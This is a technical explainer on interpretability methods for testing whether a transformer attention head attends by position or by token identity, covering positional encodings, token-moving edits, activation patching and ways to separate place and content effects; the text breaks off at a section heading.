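# Testing whether an attention head depends on position or on token value: moved tokens and repeated interventions

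## What does it mean for an attention head to depend on position?

An attention head is a small unit inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks) and predicts the next token. Its attention heads carry information from one token to another. Researchers often describe a head by the place it attends to, such as the previous token or the start of the text. Taken as a causal claim, this description implies that the head would attend to the same place even if a different token were there. Researchers can test this by moving tokens and tracing what changes, but they first need to know what a head computes and how a token's position enters the computation, which happens in more ways than the usual description suggests.

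### The parts of a head

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its results to these vectors. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. We write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$, counting from 1.

A head multiplies each $x_i$ by three matrices that the model learned in training. The products are a query vector $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key vector $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value vector $v_i = W_V x_i$. To work out how much the token at position $i$ attends to the token at position $j$, the head compares the query of the one with the key of the other. The result is the attention score:

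$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. A causal mask then sets the score to minus infinity wherever $j$ comes after $i$, so no token can draw on anything to its right. The reason lies in training, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains: a model that is learning to predict the next token must not have access to it. Next, a function called the softmax turns the scores into attention weights, positive shares that sum to 1:

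$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{u \le i} e^{s_{iu}}}$$

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight to 0.40 without changing its score, so a careful test records both scores and weights.

In the last step the head mixes the value vectors according to the weights and passes the mixture through an output matrix:

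$$c_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j$$

The model adds this $c_i$, the head contribution, to the residual stream at position $i$. Elhage and colleagues show that heads in the same layer work in parallel and their contributions add up, so we can discuss a single head's contribution separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary.

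The formula for $c_i$ has two factors, a separation that Elhage and colleagues emphasize. The attention weights determine where information comes from, and the value vectors and output matrix determine what information arrives. Where a head reads from can therefore be fixed even when the information it moves varies freely.

### Two meanings of "value"

In this literature, "value" sometimes means which token is at a position, as in "the head responds to position, not value", and sometimes means the vector $v_j$. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) uses the word both ways. It describes a positional head's score as not depending on "the value of the key vector", but its definition of a head includes a "Value function" that produces the value vectors. It is safer to say "token identity" for which word or symbol a token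 is, and "value vector" for what the head copies.

A head's attention weights can depend only on position while its output also depends on token identity. If a head always attends to the previous token, replacing the name "Bob" in that position with "Eve" leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the output, because the head now copies a different value vector. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the head is sensitive to token identity, and both be right about what they measured, if one looked only at the weights and the other only at the output.

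### Three meanings of "position"

"Position" needs the same treatment. Take the sentence "Ann saw Bob and waved", with one token per word, and suppose that a head at "waved" attends to "Bob". Bob's absolute position is 3, his index from the start. His relative distance is 2, the number of places between "waved" at 5 and "Bob" at 3. His order slot is second, because he is the second of two names. Small edits pull the three apart:

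| Sentence | Absolute position of "Bob" | Relative distance from "waved" | Order slot among the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann saw Bob and waved | 3 | 2 | second |
| Today Ann saw Bob and waved | 4 | 2 | second |
| Ann saw Bob and briefly waved | 3 | 3 | second |
| She saw Bob and waved | 3 | 2 | first |
| Bob saw Ann and waved | 1 | 4 | first |

Swapping the two names is the most natural way to move Bob, but it changes all three quantities at once. The result can therefore support the claim that position matters, but it can't be used to determine which kind of position matters. Unlike the other two quantities, order slot is not supplied by any standard encoding, so the model has to compute it from the text.

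### How position enters the score

The score formula alone does not depend on token order. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, therefore added a position vector to each token's input vector. It tried both learned vectors and fixed ones built from sine waves, and the results were nearly identical. According to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), GPT-style models later used learned vectors, and more recent models often use rotation.

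With added vectors, the input to the first layer is $x_i = w_i + p_i$, where $w_i$ depends on token identity and $p_i$ on absolute position. Multiplying out the score gives four terms, which Ke, He and Liu (2020), in *Rethinking Positional Encoding in Language Pre-training*, name after what each one compares:

$$\sqrt{d}\,s_{ij} = \underbrace{(W_Q w_i)\cdot(W_K w_j)}_{\text{word-to-word}} + \underbrace{(W_Q w_i)\cdot(W_K p_j)}_{\text{word-to-position}} + \underbrace{(W_Q p_i)\cdot(W_K w_j)}_{\text{position-to-word}} + \underbrace{(W_Q p_i)\cdot(W_K p_j)}_{\text{position-to-position}}$$

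When the attended token moves and the attending token stays where it is, the word-to-word and position-to-word terms move with the attended token because they contain $w_j$. The word-to-position and position-to-position terms contain $p_j$, so they stay at the original position. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, so a term affects attention only if it varies across positions. A first-layer head therefore attends by position when the terms with $p_j$ vary much more across positions than the terms with $w_j$ do.

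Ke and colleagues plotted the four terms for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions, on a batch of sentences. The two mixed terms looked uniform. If that held for every head, the score would reduce to a content part plus a position part, and the question would be easier to answer. But they judged this by eye, in one model without a causal mask. The expansion is also exact only in the first layer, because in later layers $x_i$ contains everything the earlier layers have added.

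An attention head can attend to a relative distance even when the model uses absolute position vectors. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the vectors follow sine waves, shifting by a fixed number of places rotates them, and the query and key matrices can select one particular shift. In their one-layer models, a few heads attended much more strongly at certain distances, including one that attended to either the current token or the previous one.

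Rotary positional encoding, or RoPE, builds the rotation in. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, split each query and key into pairs of coordinates and turn every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. With $R_i$ for the rotation at position $i$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(R_i q_i)\cdot(R_j k_j)}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{q_i^{\top} R_{j-i}\, k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

In RoPE, the rotations of the query and key partly cancel, so the score depends on their positions only through the difference $j-i$. Moving both tokens a hundred places to the right therefore leaves the score unchanged if the query and key are the same. Pairs of coordinates rotate at different speeds, from one radian per place down to roughly a ten-thousandth of a radian, and trained heads differ in which speeds they use. Because RoPE applies position by multiplication, where the older scheme used addition,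 distance changes how a given query and key match, and the score has no separate position term that a researcher could delete.

Some models use a design between these two and add a number that depends only on distance, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + b_{i-j}$. Others use no positional encoding (NoPE), which leaves $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}$. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift towards NoPE in models that alternate between layers with a short reach and layers that span the whole text, and gives Kimi K3 as an example.

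### The other routes

One might conclude that a NoPE head cannot depend on position. Its score function does not, but position has other ways in.

The causal mask is one source of information about absolute position. A token at position 5 attends over five positions and a token at position 500 over five hundred, so the softmax denominator depends on absolute position even if every score depends only on distance. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) separates this effect from absolute-position information already in the residual stream by removing the mask from a trained model without retraining it. Every token then attends over the same number of positions, so any remaining dependence on absolute position must come from the residual stream. The split is approximate because removing the mask also changes the model's activations.

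Position can also affect a head's output through the value vector. With added position vectors, $v_j = W_V w_j + W_V p_j$, so a head copies some information about position along with the token. A head that attends to "Bob" at any position is following token identity, but its contribution still changes when "Bob" moves from position 3 to position 4, and a later layer may use the difference. If we measure only the final output, this head looks positional. RoPE prevents this in the first layer because it rotates queries and keys but not value vectors, as the formulas in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) show. In later layers, the value vector can still carry position, because $v_j$ is computed from $x_j$, which may by then contain information about position.

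Position can also affect a head through earlier layers, which is probably the most troublesome route for anyone running a test. The token "dog" can attend to two earlier words in "man ate dog" but to none in "dog ate man". After one layer, the residual stream at "dog" may therefore differ between the two sentences, and this difference can affect a later head's queries, keys or value vectors even if that head has no positional encoding of its own. An order slot such as "second name" presumably has to arise this way.

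Dawes and colleagues worked out one version of the mechanism. If a layer averages over a sliding window of 64 tokens, its outputs at neighbouring positions share 63 of their 64 inputs, outputs two places apart share 62, and so on until the windows no longer overlap. Nearby positions therefore end up with similar vectors, and a later NoPE head can turn that similarity into a preference for recent tokens. In their models of about 350 million parameters, this preference was present at the start of training and grew stronger. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports that the causal mask also gives earlier tokens more influence with each layer, which works against the decay with distance that RoPE produces within a single layer. Because these effects develop across layers, one head's score formula is a poor guide to how position matters in the model as a whole.

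### From attention maps to interventions

The usual evidence for a positional head is an attention map, a grid of attention weights for one text. Suppose the map for "Ann saw Bob and waved" has most of the weight from "waved" on "Bob". The head may favour the position two steps back, the second name, names in general, or the token "Bob", and the map is consistent with all four. Looking at more text helps only to a limited extent, because position and token are correlated in ordinary writing. For example, sentences tend to start with certain words, and articles come shortly before nouns. A large weight also doesn't show whether what the head copied affects the model's output.

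Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, frame the problem using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its lowest rung is association (does A go with B?) and the next is intervention (does changing A change B?). Evidence from one rung is not enough to support claims on the rung above. An attention map is evidence of association, so it can't establish that a head attends to a token because of its position, which is a claim about intervention.

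In an intervention, a researcher changes one thing, either in the text (for example, by moving a token) or inside the model, then lets the rest of the computation run as usual and compares the outcome with the unmodified run. Activation patching is the standard way to intervene inside the model. The researcher runs the model on one text, the donor run, and saves an internal activation, such as one head's contribution at the last position. She then runs the model on a second text, the recipient run, replaces the same activation with the saved one, and lets the later layers finish. Any change in the output is an effect of that replacement. She can also patch only the attention weights or only the value vectors, to study separately where the head attends and what information it passes on.

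Researchers commonly measure the change with the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For "Ann saw Bob and waved to", that could be the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Ann". If the logit difference is 3.0 in the recipient run and 0.5 after the patch, the effect is a drop of 2.5. The subtraction removes whatever raises both names equally, such as a general expectation that some name comes next. Joshi and colleagues would add that such a result covers the edit and prompts tested. Whether it holds for others is a separate question, and it can mislead even for the ones tested.

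### The claim under test

Urrutia and colleagues define positional and symbolic behaviour exactly, by rearranging the vectors before the attending token while keeping that token fixed. A head behaves positionally if the score at each position stays the same regardless of which vector is now there. It behaves symbolically if each vector keeps its score wherever it moves. A head can do both on the same input only if it gives all the earlier positions the same score.

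By this definition a NoPE head is symbolic on every input, which sounds odd next to the evidence from Dawes and colleagues. The two fit together once one notices what moves. Urrutia and colleagues rearrange the vectors that reach the head, and in a deep layer those vectors already contain traces of where their tokens stood. Moving a token in the text changes the vectors themselves. A claim about tokens therefore needs a test on tokens, and it should run all the way to the output:

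*For a given head, a fixed attending token and a stated set of texts, moving a token to another place without changing its identity leaves the head's attention weights at the same places, and the resulting change in the head contribution changes the logit difference.*

A claim that an attention head depends on position must specify whether "position" means absolute position, relative distance or order slot. The claim has two parts, and either can be false on its own. The attention weights may follow the token when it moves, or they may stay at the same position while the rest of the model doesn't use what the head copied.

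## How can a token be moved, and what else changes when it moves?

A test of this claim has to move a token without changing its identity. Researchers do this by editing the text, the position numbers the model receives, or vectors inside the model. Every method changes something besides the position, so the choice depends mostly on which side effects are acceptable.

### Moving a token in the text

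The simplest method is to swap two tokens or two blocks of text. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (2024) did this with whole documents, comparing results when the document containing the answer was at the beginning, middle or end of a list, and when the list was shuffled. A swap keeps the same words and total length, but it changes absolute position, relative distance and order slot together. It often changes the meaning too. Swapping the names in "Ann saw Bob and waved" changes who waves, so a model's answer may change because the sentence means something different.

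Adding a prefix, as in "Today Ann saw Bob and waved", shifts every later token but keeps the distances between them, so it is a natural test of absolute position. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used it this way in GPT-2 small. However, every original token can now attend to the prefix. The original first word is also no longer first, which matters because many heads attend heavily to the start of the text.

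A researcher can also insert filler between the token and the one that attends to it. Changing "Ann saw Bob and waved" to "Ann saw Bob and briefly waved" raises the distance between "Bob" and "waved" from 2 to 3. The causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting "Bob", so its key and value vectors stay the same in every layer. However, "waved" is now one position later, has one more token to attend to, and may have a different query.

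The choice of filler also matters. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) moved one segment of a text to different positions and replaced the rest with "Lorem Ipsum" dummy text or, in a second version, padding tokens. Replacing the other segments limits interference from their meaning, but it also produces text that looks little like ordinary writing.

### What a moved token has absorbed

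Swapping two names also changes what the model has already mixed into each name. Suppose that a first-layer head gives equal weight to every token it can attend to, and let $a$, $s$ and $b$ be the vectors it copies from "Ann", "saw" and "Bob". Its contributions at the two names are:

| Sentence | Contribution at "Ann" | Contribution at "Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Ann saw Bob and waved | $a$ | $(a+s+b)/3$ |
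| Bob saw Ann and waved | $(b+s+a)/3$ | $b$ |

Two thirds of the attention weight at "Bob" goes to other words before the swap and none does afterward, so a second-layer head receives a different vector for "Bob". If that head's attention changes, we can't tell whether the cause is the new position of "Bob" or the loss of context.

Filling the other positions with random tokens solves only part of this problem. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* studied a two-layer model with an induction head, a head that attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Each 13-token sequence contained token A three times: once followed by B, once followed by C, and once at the end. The experiment moved the second A and the C after it step by step towards the end, filled the other positions with random tokens, and averaged over 2,000 sequences per placement. The head attended more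 to C when C was closer to the end.

On random sequences, the upward trend persisted even when the position vectors were completely removed, although it looks like a preference for recent positions. *'Recency bias' in an induction head* tentatively attributes the trend to averaging. The average of $n$ unrelated vectors of equal length is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as long as each of them, which is 0.71 for two tokens and 0.14 for fifty. Most first-layer heads in the model compute something close to such an average, so their contributions shrink as the text gets longer. Random filler randomizes the information a token takes in, but the amount of text it averages over still grows with its position.

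### Changing the position index

Each token has a position index, which determines its position vector or its rotation. The indices normally run 1, 2, 3 and so on, but a researcher can supply different ones without changing the words, their order or the causal mask. Each token can still attend to the same earlier text.

One version shifts all the indices by the same amount. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) used shifts of 16 to 1,024 places, within the range the models had trained on. The shifts changed answers in models with absolute position vectors, but not in models with RoPE or ALiBi (which adds a distance-based number to each attention score) when the distances between tokens stayed the same and the arithmetic used 32 bits. With 16-bit arithmetic, ALiBi models lost at most 0.033 in performance at a shift of 256, but 0.28 to 0.36 at a shift of 1,024.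 BLOOM computes its distance term from the key's absolute position, and the rounding error grows with the index. A researcher who saw only the changed answers might mistake the effect of rounding for evidence that the model uses absolute position.

*Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) also shifted position indices while keeping the text fixed, using prompts such as "The capital of France is". In GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors, the top prediction stayed the same under moderate shifts, although the model was less stable than those with RoPE. This is compatible with the changed answers in the 2026 experiment, since the top prediction for an easy prompt can stay the same even when the logits change substantially.

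Moving the start marker along with the other tokens can inflate the effect of a shift. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) shifted all indices in several models and found poor task performance throughout. In models that read in both directions, much of the loss came from moving this marker, and performance improved significantly when it kept its usual index.

Under RoPE, shifting every index is nearly an empty test because the scores depend only on differences. The informative edit gives new indices to some tokens and not others. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, did this in a robot-control model that produces 50 action tokens at a time, refining them from noise. The first and last action tokens receive extra attention. The researchers held the queries and keys fixed before rotation, then compared normal rotation, no rotation, and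 a cyclic shift that gave the two extreme positions to the middle tokens. Action tokens attend to one another in both directions, so the causal mask doesn't interfere. Averaged over heads and 2,013 action sequences, the combined attention to two tokens was as follows at the middle stage of refinement, where even attention would give 0.040:

| Layer (from 0) | End tokens, normal rotation | End tokens, no rotation | End tokens, after the shift | Middle tokens, after the shift |
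|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.033 | 0.073 |
| 12 | 0.157 | 0.154 | 0.094 | 0.061 |

In layer 0, the extra attention went to whichever tokens held the extreme positions. Removing the rotation in layer 12 alone made almost no difference, but when Zheng and colleagues also removed the rotation of the action tokens from all the earlier layers, attention fell to 0.040. The vectors that reached layer 12 therefore already carried position information from earlier layers. At the last stage of refinement, the same removal left about 0.06, so position doesn't fully explain the attention there.

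A researcher can also change the rotation of one key. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position. This did not substantially reduce the heavy attention to the first token in any of five models. Only the key's rotation changed, so position could still have had its effect through the mask, which prevented the first token from attending to anything but itself.

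Huang, Chlon and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Finite Attention Responses From RoPE Derivatives*, rotated the stored keys of the example tokens in a prompt as if the tokens stood 16 or 128 places away. They made 92,160 such edits in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, each at a single layer, with the query, value vectors and mask fixed. Some edits rotated all the coordinate pairs and others only a band of them. The logit difference changed by 0.06 to 0.09 on average, depending on the task. A small move in the text can affect some parts of a head much more than others. A shift of 16 places rotates the fastest pair by 16 radians, about two and a half full turns, but rotates the slowest third of the pairs by at most 0.0015 radians.

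It is also possible to edit the encoding itself. For one coordinate pair with rotation speed $\theta$, the rotated product of query and key is

$$q^{\top}R_{j-i}\,k = \cos(\theta(j-i))\,(q_1k_1+q_2k_2) + \sin(\theta(j-i))\,(q_2k_1-q_1k_2)$$

The cosine term is the same for a token one place back as for a token one place ahead, so only the sine term distinguishes the two directions. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) deleted the sine term in individual heads and found that positional attention depended on it in specific heads, with no smooth pattern across the model. Deleting the term removes positional information without moving a token, so it can show that a head depends on the encoding but not where the head would attend after a token moved.

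### Exchanging vectors inside a head

To avoid the change in context, a researcher can leave the sentence as it is and exchange key vectors within one head. Urrutia and colleagues define positional and symbolic behaviour with this kind of exchange. In "Ann saw Bob and waved", she takes the keys of "Ann" ($k_1$) and "Bob" ($k_3$), puts each in the other's place, and recomputes the scores from "waved":

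$$s'_{51} = \frac{q_5^{\top}R_{-4}\,k_3}{\sqrt{d}} \qquad\qquad s'_{53} = \frac{q_5^{\top}R_{-2}\,k_1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Bob's key is the same vector as before, so context can't explain any change in the scores. The researcher has to exchange the keys before they are rotated, because otherwise Bob's key keeps its old rotation and produces its old score in the new place. Every head would then appear to follow the token, even one that attends purely by position.

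The drawback is that this creates a state no real sentence would produce. Bob's key contains traces of "Ann saw", but in real text a token at position 1 can attend only to itself. The head's response may therefore not match its response to any real sentence.

The researcher also has to decide what happens to the value vectors. If keys and value vectors move together in a NoPE head, the head contribution doesn't change, because the sum contains the same terms in a different order. If only the keys move, the value vectors stay in place but get new attention weights. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) moved only the keys in a task where the model continues a number sequence. It exchanged the keys of positions 25 and 27 from a chosen layer onward and restored the original value vectors. It then measured how the edit changed the probabilities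 of two answers, one using the numerical step at position 25 and the other using the step at position 27.

### Patching from a reordered prompt

Activation patching can copy activations from a run on a reordered prompt (the donor) into a run on the original prompt (the recipient), so the recipient text keeps its meaning and right answer. Wang and colleagues also used path patching, a stricter version that measures the patched head's effect on a chosen target while holding the other heads at their original activations. This excludes effects that travel through other heads in between.

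Patching shows where in the model an effect occurs, but it doesn't remove the side effects of the reordering. If the donor prompt swapped two names, the saved activation reflects both their new positions and their new context.

Huang and colleagues measured how large each part is. They reordered the examples in prompts for three tasks and computed the combined output of a layer's heads in four ways. Write $o^{ab}$ for this output, where $a$ is 1 if the positions come from the reordered prompt and 0 if they come from the original, and $b$ does the same for the query, key and value vectors before rotation. The total change then splits exactly:

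$$o^{11}-o^{00} = \underbrace{(o^{10}-o^{00})}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{(o^{01}-o^{00})}_{\text{context}} + \underbrace{(o^{11}-o^{10}-o^{01}+o^{00})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

They projected each part onto the total change, which gives shares that sum to 1 and can be negative. With 256 sets of prompts per task, the shares were:

| Layer (from 0) | Position | Context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
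| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 14 | −0.024 to 0.099 | 0.935 to 0.967 | −0.034 to 0.079 |
| 21 | −0.004 to 0.028 | 0.953 to 0.976 | 0.004 to 0.051 |

In the deeper layers, then, a swap in the text almost entirely tests changed context, while an edit to the rotation at one of those layers tests something else. Position can still matter there, because "context" includes whatever earlier layers computed from position, and the layer-12 result in the robot model shows that this can be most of the effect. To separate it from the rest of the context, a researcher has to edit positions in the earlier layers too.

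### What each move changes

In the table below, "Bob" is the moved token and "waved" is the attending token. In the last row, "donor" means that the change is present only in the patched activation.

| Move | Absolute position | Relative distance | Order slot | Neighbouring tokens | Earlier text it can attend to | Meaning | Distance from training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two names | changes | changes | changes | change | changes | often changes | small |
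| Add a prefix | changes | same | same, if the prefix has no names | same | grows | nearly the same | small |
| Insert filler after the token | same | changes | same | same, unless the filler is adjacent | same | nearly the same | small, larger for random filler |
| Shift all position indices | changes | same | same | same | same | same | almost none under RoPE, larger with learned vectors |
| Shift one token's index | changes | changes | same | same | same | same | moderate, as two tokens may share an index |
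| Exchange keys in one head | changes for the key | changes for the key | same | same | same | same | large |
| Patch from a reordered run | donor | donor | donor | donor | donor | same | moderate, as the run mixes two texts |

Of the edits in the table, only the shift of all indices changes absolute position alone in a model that also uses the causal mask normally. For testing relative distance, the best pair is probably adding filler and shifting one index. Filler changes the information "waved" has received from earlier tokens, but not Bob's vectors. Shifting one index keeps the text the same, though it may create an unfamiliar arrangement of positions. If both edits give the same result, neither side effect is likely to explain it.

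### Changing the token and keeping the place

The complementary intervention puts a different token in the same position. A test needs it because swapping two tokens can't distinguish a head that depends on position from one that depends on a property both tokens share. Suppose a head attends to names in general. After "Ann" and "Bob" trade places, both positions still hold names, so the attention to each position stays the same and the head appears to depend on position. Replacing "Bob" with "rain" would reveal that the head depends on names, because its attention to that position would drop.

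Replacement has the opposite weakness. If attention to position 3 drops when "Bob" is replaced, the head is sensitive to token identity, but it might attend to "Bob" only at position 3. Combining replacement with moving the token gives four cases, with either "Bob" or another token in either the old place or the new one. With fewer than four cases, some patterns can't be told apart. The next section explains which conclusion each pattern supports.

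Wang and colleagues built their donor prompts in this way. In a typical prompt, Mary and John go to the store, John gives a drink to someone, and the model has to name that person. One edit swapped Mary with the first John. Another replaced each name with a random new one everywhere it appeared. Combining the edits let them vary position and name information separately. They patched the results into the original sentence, so the right answer was "Mary" in every condition.

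Value vectors can be changed in the same way. Zheng and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed and gave value vectors the direction they had in a different scene, without changing their length. This lowered the robot's success rate by 3 to 7 percentage points when done at the two end tokens, and by 25 to 28 points at two other tokens. The comparison is uneven because the robot carries out the actions of both of those other tokens but of only one end token. Still, the content at a position that attracts extra attention doesn't necessarily matter most.

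### Keeping tokens aligned

A replacement must have the same number of tokens as the text it replaces. If the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, breaks a new name into two pieces, every later token moves one place to the right, so an edit meant to change identity also changes position. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using only one-token names, places and objects, with the names drawn from a list of 100. In their patching experiments, Huang and colleagues checked that the two prompts had equal length, that the edited spans lined up, and that every token outside those spans was identical.

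Swaps can also break alignment. If you swap a seven-token block with a nine-token block, every token between them moves by two positions. Urrutia and colleagues swapped blocks that each held one sentence, such as "Alice likes the color Red". They let the block boundaries move with the sentences and compared the average attention weight in each block. This makes blocks of different lengths comparable, but the tokens between them still shift, so blocks of equal length are safer.

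Moving a word can also change its token, because GPT-2's tokenizer usually includes the preceding space. "Bob" at the very start of a text and "Bob" in the middle of a sentence are therefore different tokens. If our example started with one of the names, swapping Ann and Bob would change both tokens. Putting another word before the first name prevents this, and every template Wang and colleagues list begins with such a word, for example "Then" or "When".

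## Which result shows that position, not value, carries the effect?

If a head's attention depends on position, its attention weights stay at the same positions when the tokens move, whereas if it depends on token identity, the weights move with the tokens. Suppose a head at "waved" in "Then Ann saw Bob and waved" gives most of its weight to "Bob". After the two names are swapped, the head will give most of its weight to "Ann" if it depends on position, and still to "Bob" if it depends on identity.

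| Attention after the swap | What it supports | What could also produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the place | Position decides | The head attends to a property both tokens share, such as being a name |
| Follows the token | Token identity decides | The head attends to something that moved along with the token, such as its neighbours in a swapped block |
| Partly both | Position and identity both affect the score | Attention stays in some texts and follows in others, and the average mixes them |
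| Neither | The head responds to a particular token at a particular place | The swap changed something else, such as the query |

Urrutia and colleagues saw the two clear patterns in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, when they swapped blocks in a list of 256 people and their favourite colours. One head's weights moved with the blocks, and another's stayed in place. A third head gave nearly the same small weight to every block, which fits both predictions because exchanging two equal weights changes nothing. Checking before the swap that a head gives clearly more weight to one of the two tokens helps avoid this ambiguity.

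To check for a shared property, a researcher can also put "rain" in each place, which gives four scores to compare:

| "Bob", old place | "rain", old place | "Bob", new place | "rain", new place | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | low | low | Position decides |
| high | low | high | low | Token identity (or a property "rain" lacks) decides |
| high | low | low | low | Only "Bob" in the old place gets a high score |
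| high | high | high | low | Either the token or the place is enough |
| high | high | high | high | Neither makes a difference |

The test needs "rain" in the old position to distinguish a head that depends on position from one that needs both the token and the position. It also needs "Bob" in the new position to distinguish a head that depends on the token from one that needs both, and "rain" in the new position to tell whether either factor is enough on its own or neither matters.

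### Measuring both effects at once

Real scores are rarely just high or low. Suppose that a head's score is the sum of a content score, which is 2 for token A and 0 for token B, and a place score, which is 0 for the first place and 1 for the second. With only these two tokens, the two orders give:

| Order | Score, first place | Score, second place | Weight, first place | Weight, second place | Log-odds, first over second |
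|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | +1 |
| B, A | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 | −3 |

The log-odds are the logarithm of one weight divided by the other. Both weights have the same softmax denominator, which cancels, so the log-odds equal the difference between the scores: $\ln(a_1/a_2) = s_1 - s_2$. The place effect (first minus second) counts the same way in both orders, while the content effect (A minus B) changes sign. Half the sum of the log-odds therefore gives the place effect, and half the gap gives the content effect:

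$$\text{place} = \frac{1 + (-3)}{2} = -1 \qquad\qquad \text{content} = \frac{1 - (-3)}{2} = 2$$

Position affects the log-odds about half as much as content does. This effect is easy to miss in an attention map because A receives the larger weight in both orders, as it would if attention depended only on the token.

Raw weights don't separate in this way. Moving A from the first place to the second raises its weight by 0.22, from 0.73 to 0.95. If A's content score were 6, the same move would raise its weight by only 0.006, from 0.993 to 0.999, even though the place effect would still be −1. Weights can't go above 1, so the same change in score has less effect on a weight that is already near 1. Adding other tokens to the text lowers both weights but leaves the log-odds between A and B unchanged.

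The calculation assumes that the place effect is the same for both tokens. A different head might score B as 0 in both places, but A as 1 in the first place and 3 in the second. The log-odds would again be +1 and −3, and the weights would match those in the table, but position would affect only A. The formula would still give a place effect of −1, which is the average of −2 for A and 0 for B. The two orders provide only two numbers, and both are needed to estimate the place and content effects, so the calculation can't detect an interaction between place and content.

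Putting the same token in both positions would distinguish the two heads. The additive head's log-odds would be −1 whether the repeated token is A or B, while the other head's would be −2 with A and 0 with B. Repeating a token can have side effects, however, because some heads respond to repetition. Recording the scores can also help, because the two orders contain all four combinations of token and position. But that comparison works only if the new order doesn't shift every score together, for example by changing the query. The softmax removes such a shift within a run, but the shift still distorts comparisons of scores between runs.

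Interactions are expected under RoPE because distance changes how well a query and key match. They can also be large when measured on the whole model. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave the language model Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and measured the logit difference between two answer words. Moving all the Bs from the front to the back lowered the logit difference by 0.26 when there were 50 Bs, but raised it by 1.47 when there were 150. Extrapolating from either count would therefore give the wrong sign for the other.

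### From attention to output

Scores and weights show where a head attends, but a change in attention may not change the output. If a head's weight moves from "Ann" to "Bob" and the two value vectors affect the logit difference equally, the answer stays the same. The head may also attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which adds little to the output. More attention can also make a token a less likely answer. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes copy suppression heads, which attend to a token that the model is about to predict and lower its logit.

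*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) shows how misleading attention weights can be. It tested BERT on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne" with the verb hidden. The correct verb form depends on "pictures", and BERT chose correctly in 96% of such tests. Yet the attention weights from the hidden word were worse than random scores at identifying the word that determined the answer. Another measure did much better. It set one token's value vector to zero, left all the queries and keys unchanged, and recorded how much the layer's output changed. Deleting the token from the input would have been less informative because that also changes the queries and keys, and therefore the weights.

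Activation patching can test how the head's attention affects the model's output. Suppose that a researcher patches the head's output from the swapped text into the original run, and that the head copies whichever name it attends to. If the head depends on position, its attention weights stay the same after the swap, but it copies "Ann" instead of "Bob", so the patch lowers the logit of "Bob" relative to "Ann". If it depends on identity, its attention moves to the new position of "Bob" and it still copies "Bob", so the patch changes little.

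Patching a head that has no influence on the answer also leaves the output unchanged, so a null result needs a second patch, for instance from a prompt that replaces "Bob" with another name. If this second patch changes the answer and the patch from the swapped text doesn't, the head influences the answer and its contribution depends on the token's value rather than its position.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches a head by replacing its weighted mix of value vectors just before the output matrix, and adds two controls. One control patches randomly chosen heads. The other takes the activation from a donor prompt that has the same rule and the same number of examples but different tokens. If this second patch still restores the right answer, the activation can't be doing so by carrying the identity of the donor's tokens. It could be carrying position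 or the rule itself.

Converting a head's contribution straight into logits, without patching, gives only its direct effect, which leaves out everything later layers do in response. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, compared direct and total effects in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions. The measures agreed only somewhat. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one head in layer 24 had a large total effect mainly because it changed the queries of later heads. Li and colleagues found better agreement in Pythia-410M, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.88 between the summed direct effects and the effects of patching across 500 sampled sets of heads for each ordering of the symbols. Direct effects are a reasonable way to choose which heads to test,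 but patching is necessary to support the claim about the output.

### Weights or value vectors?

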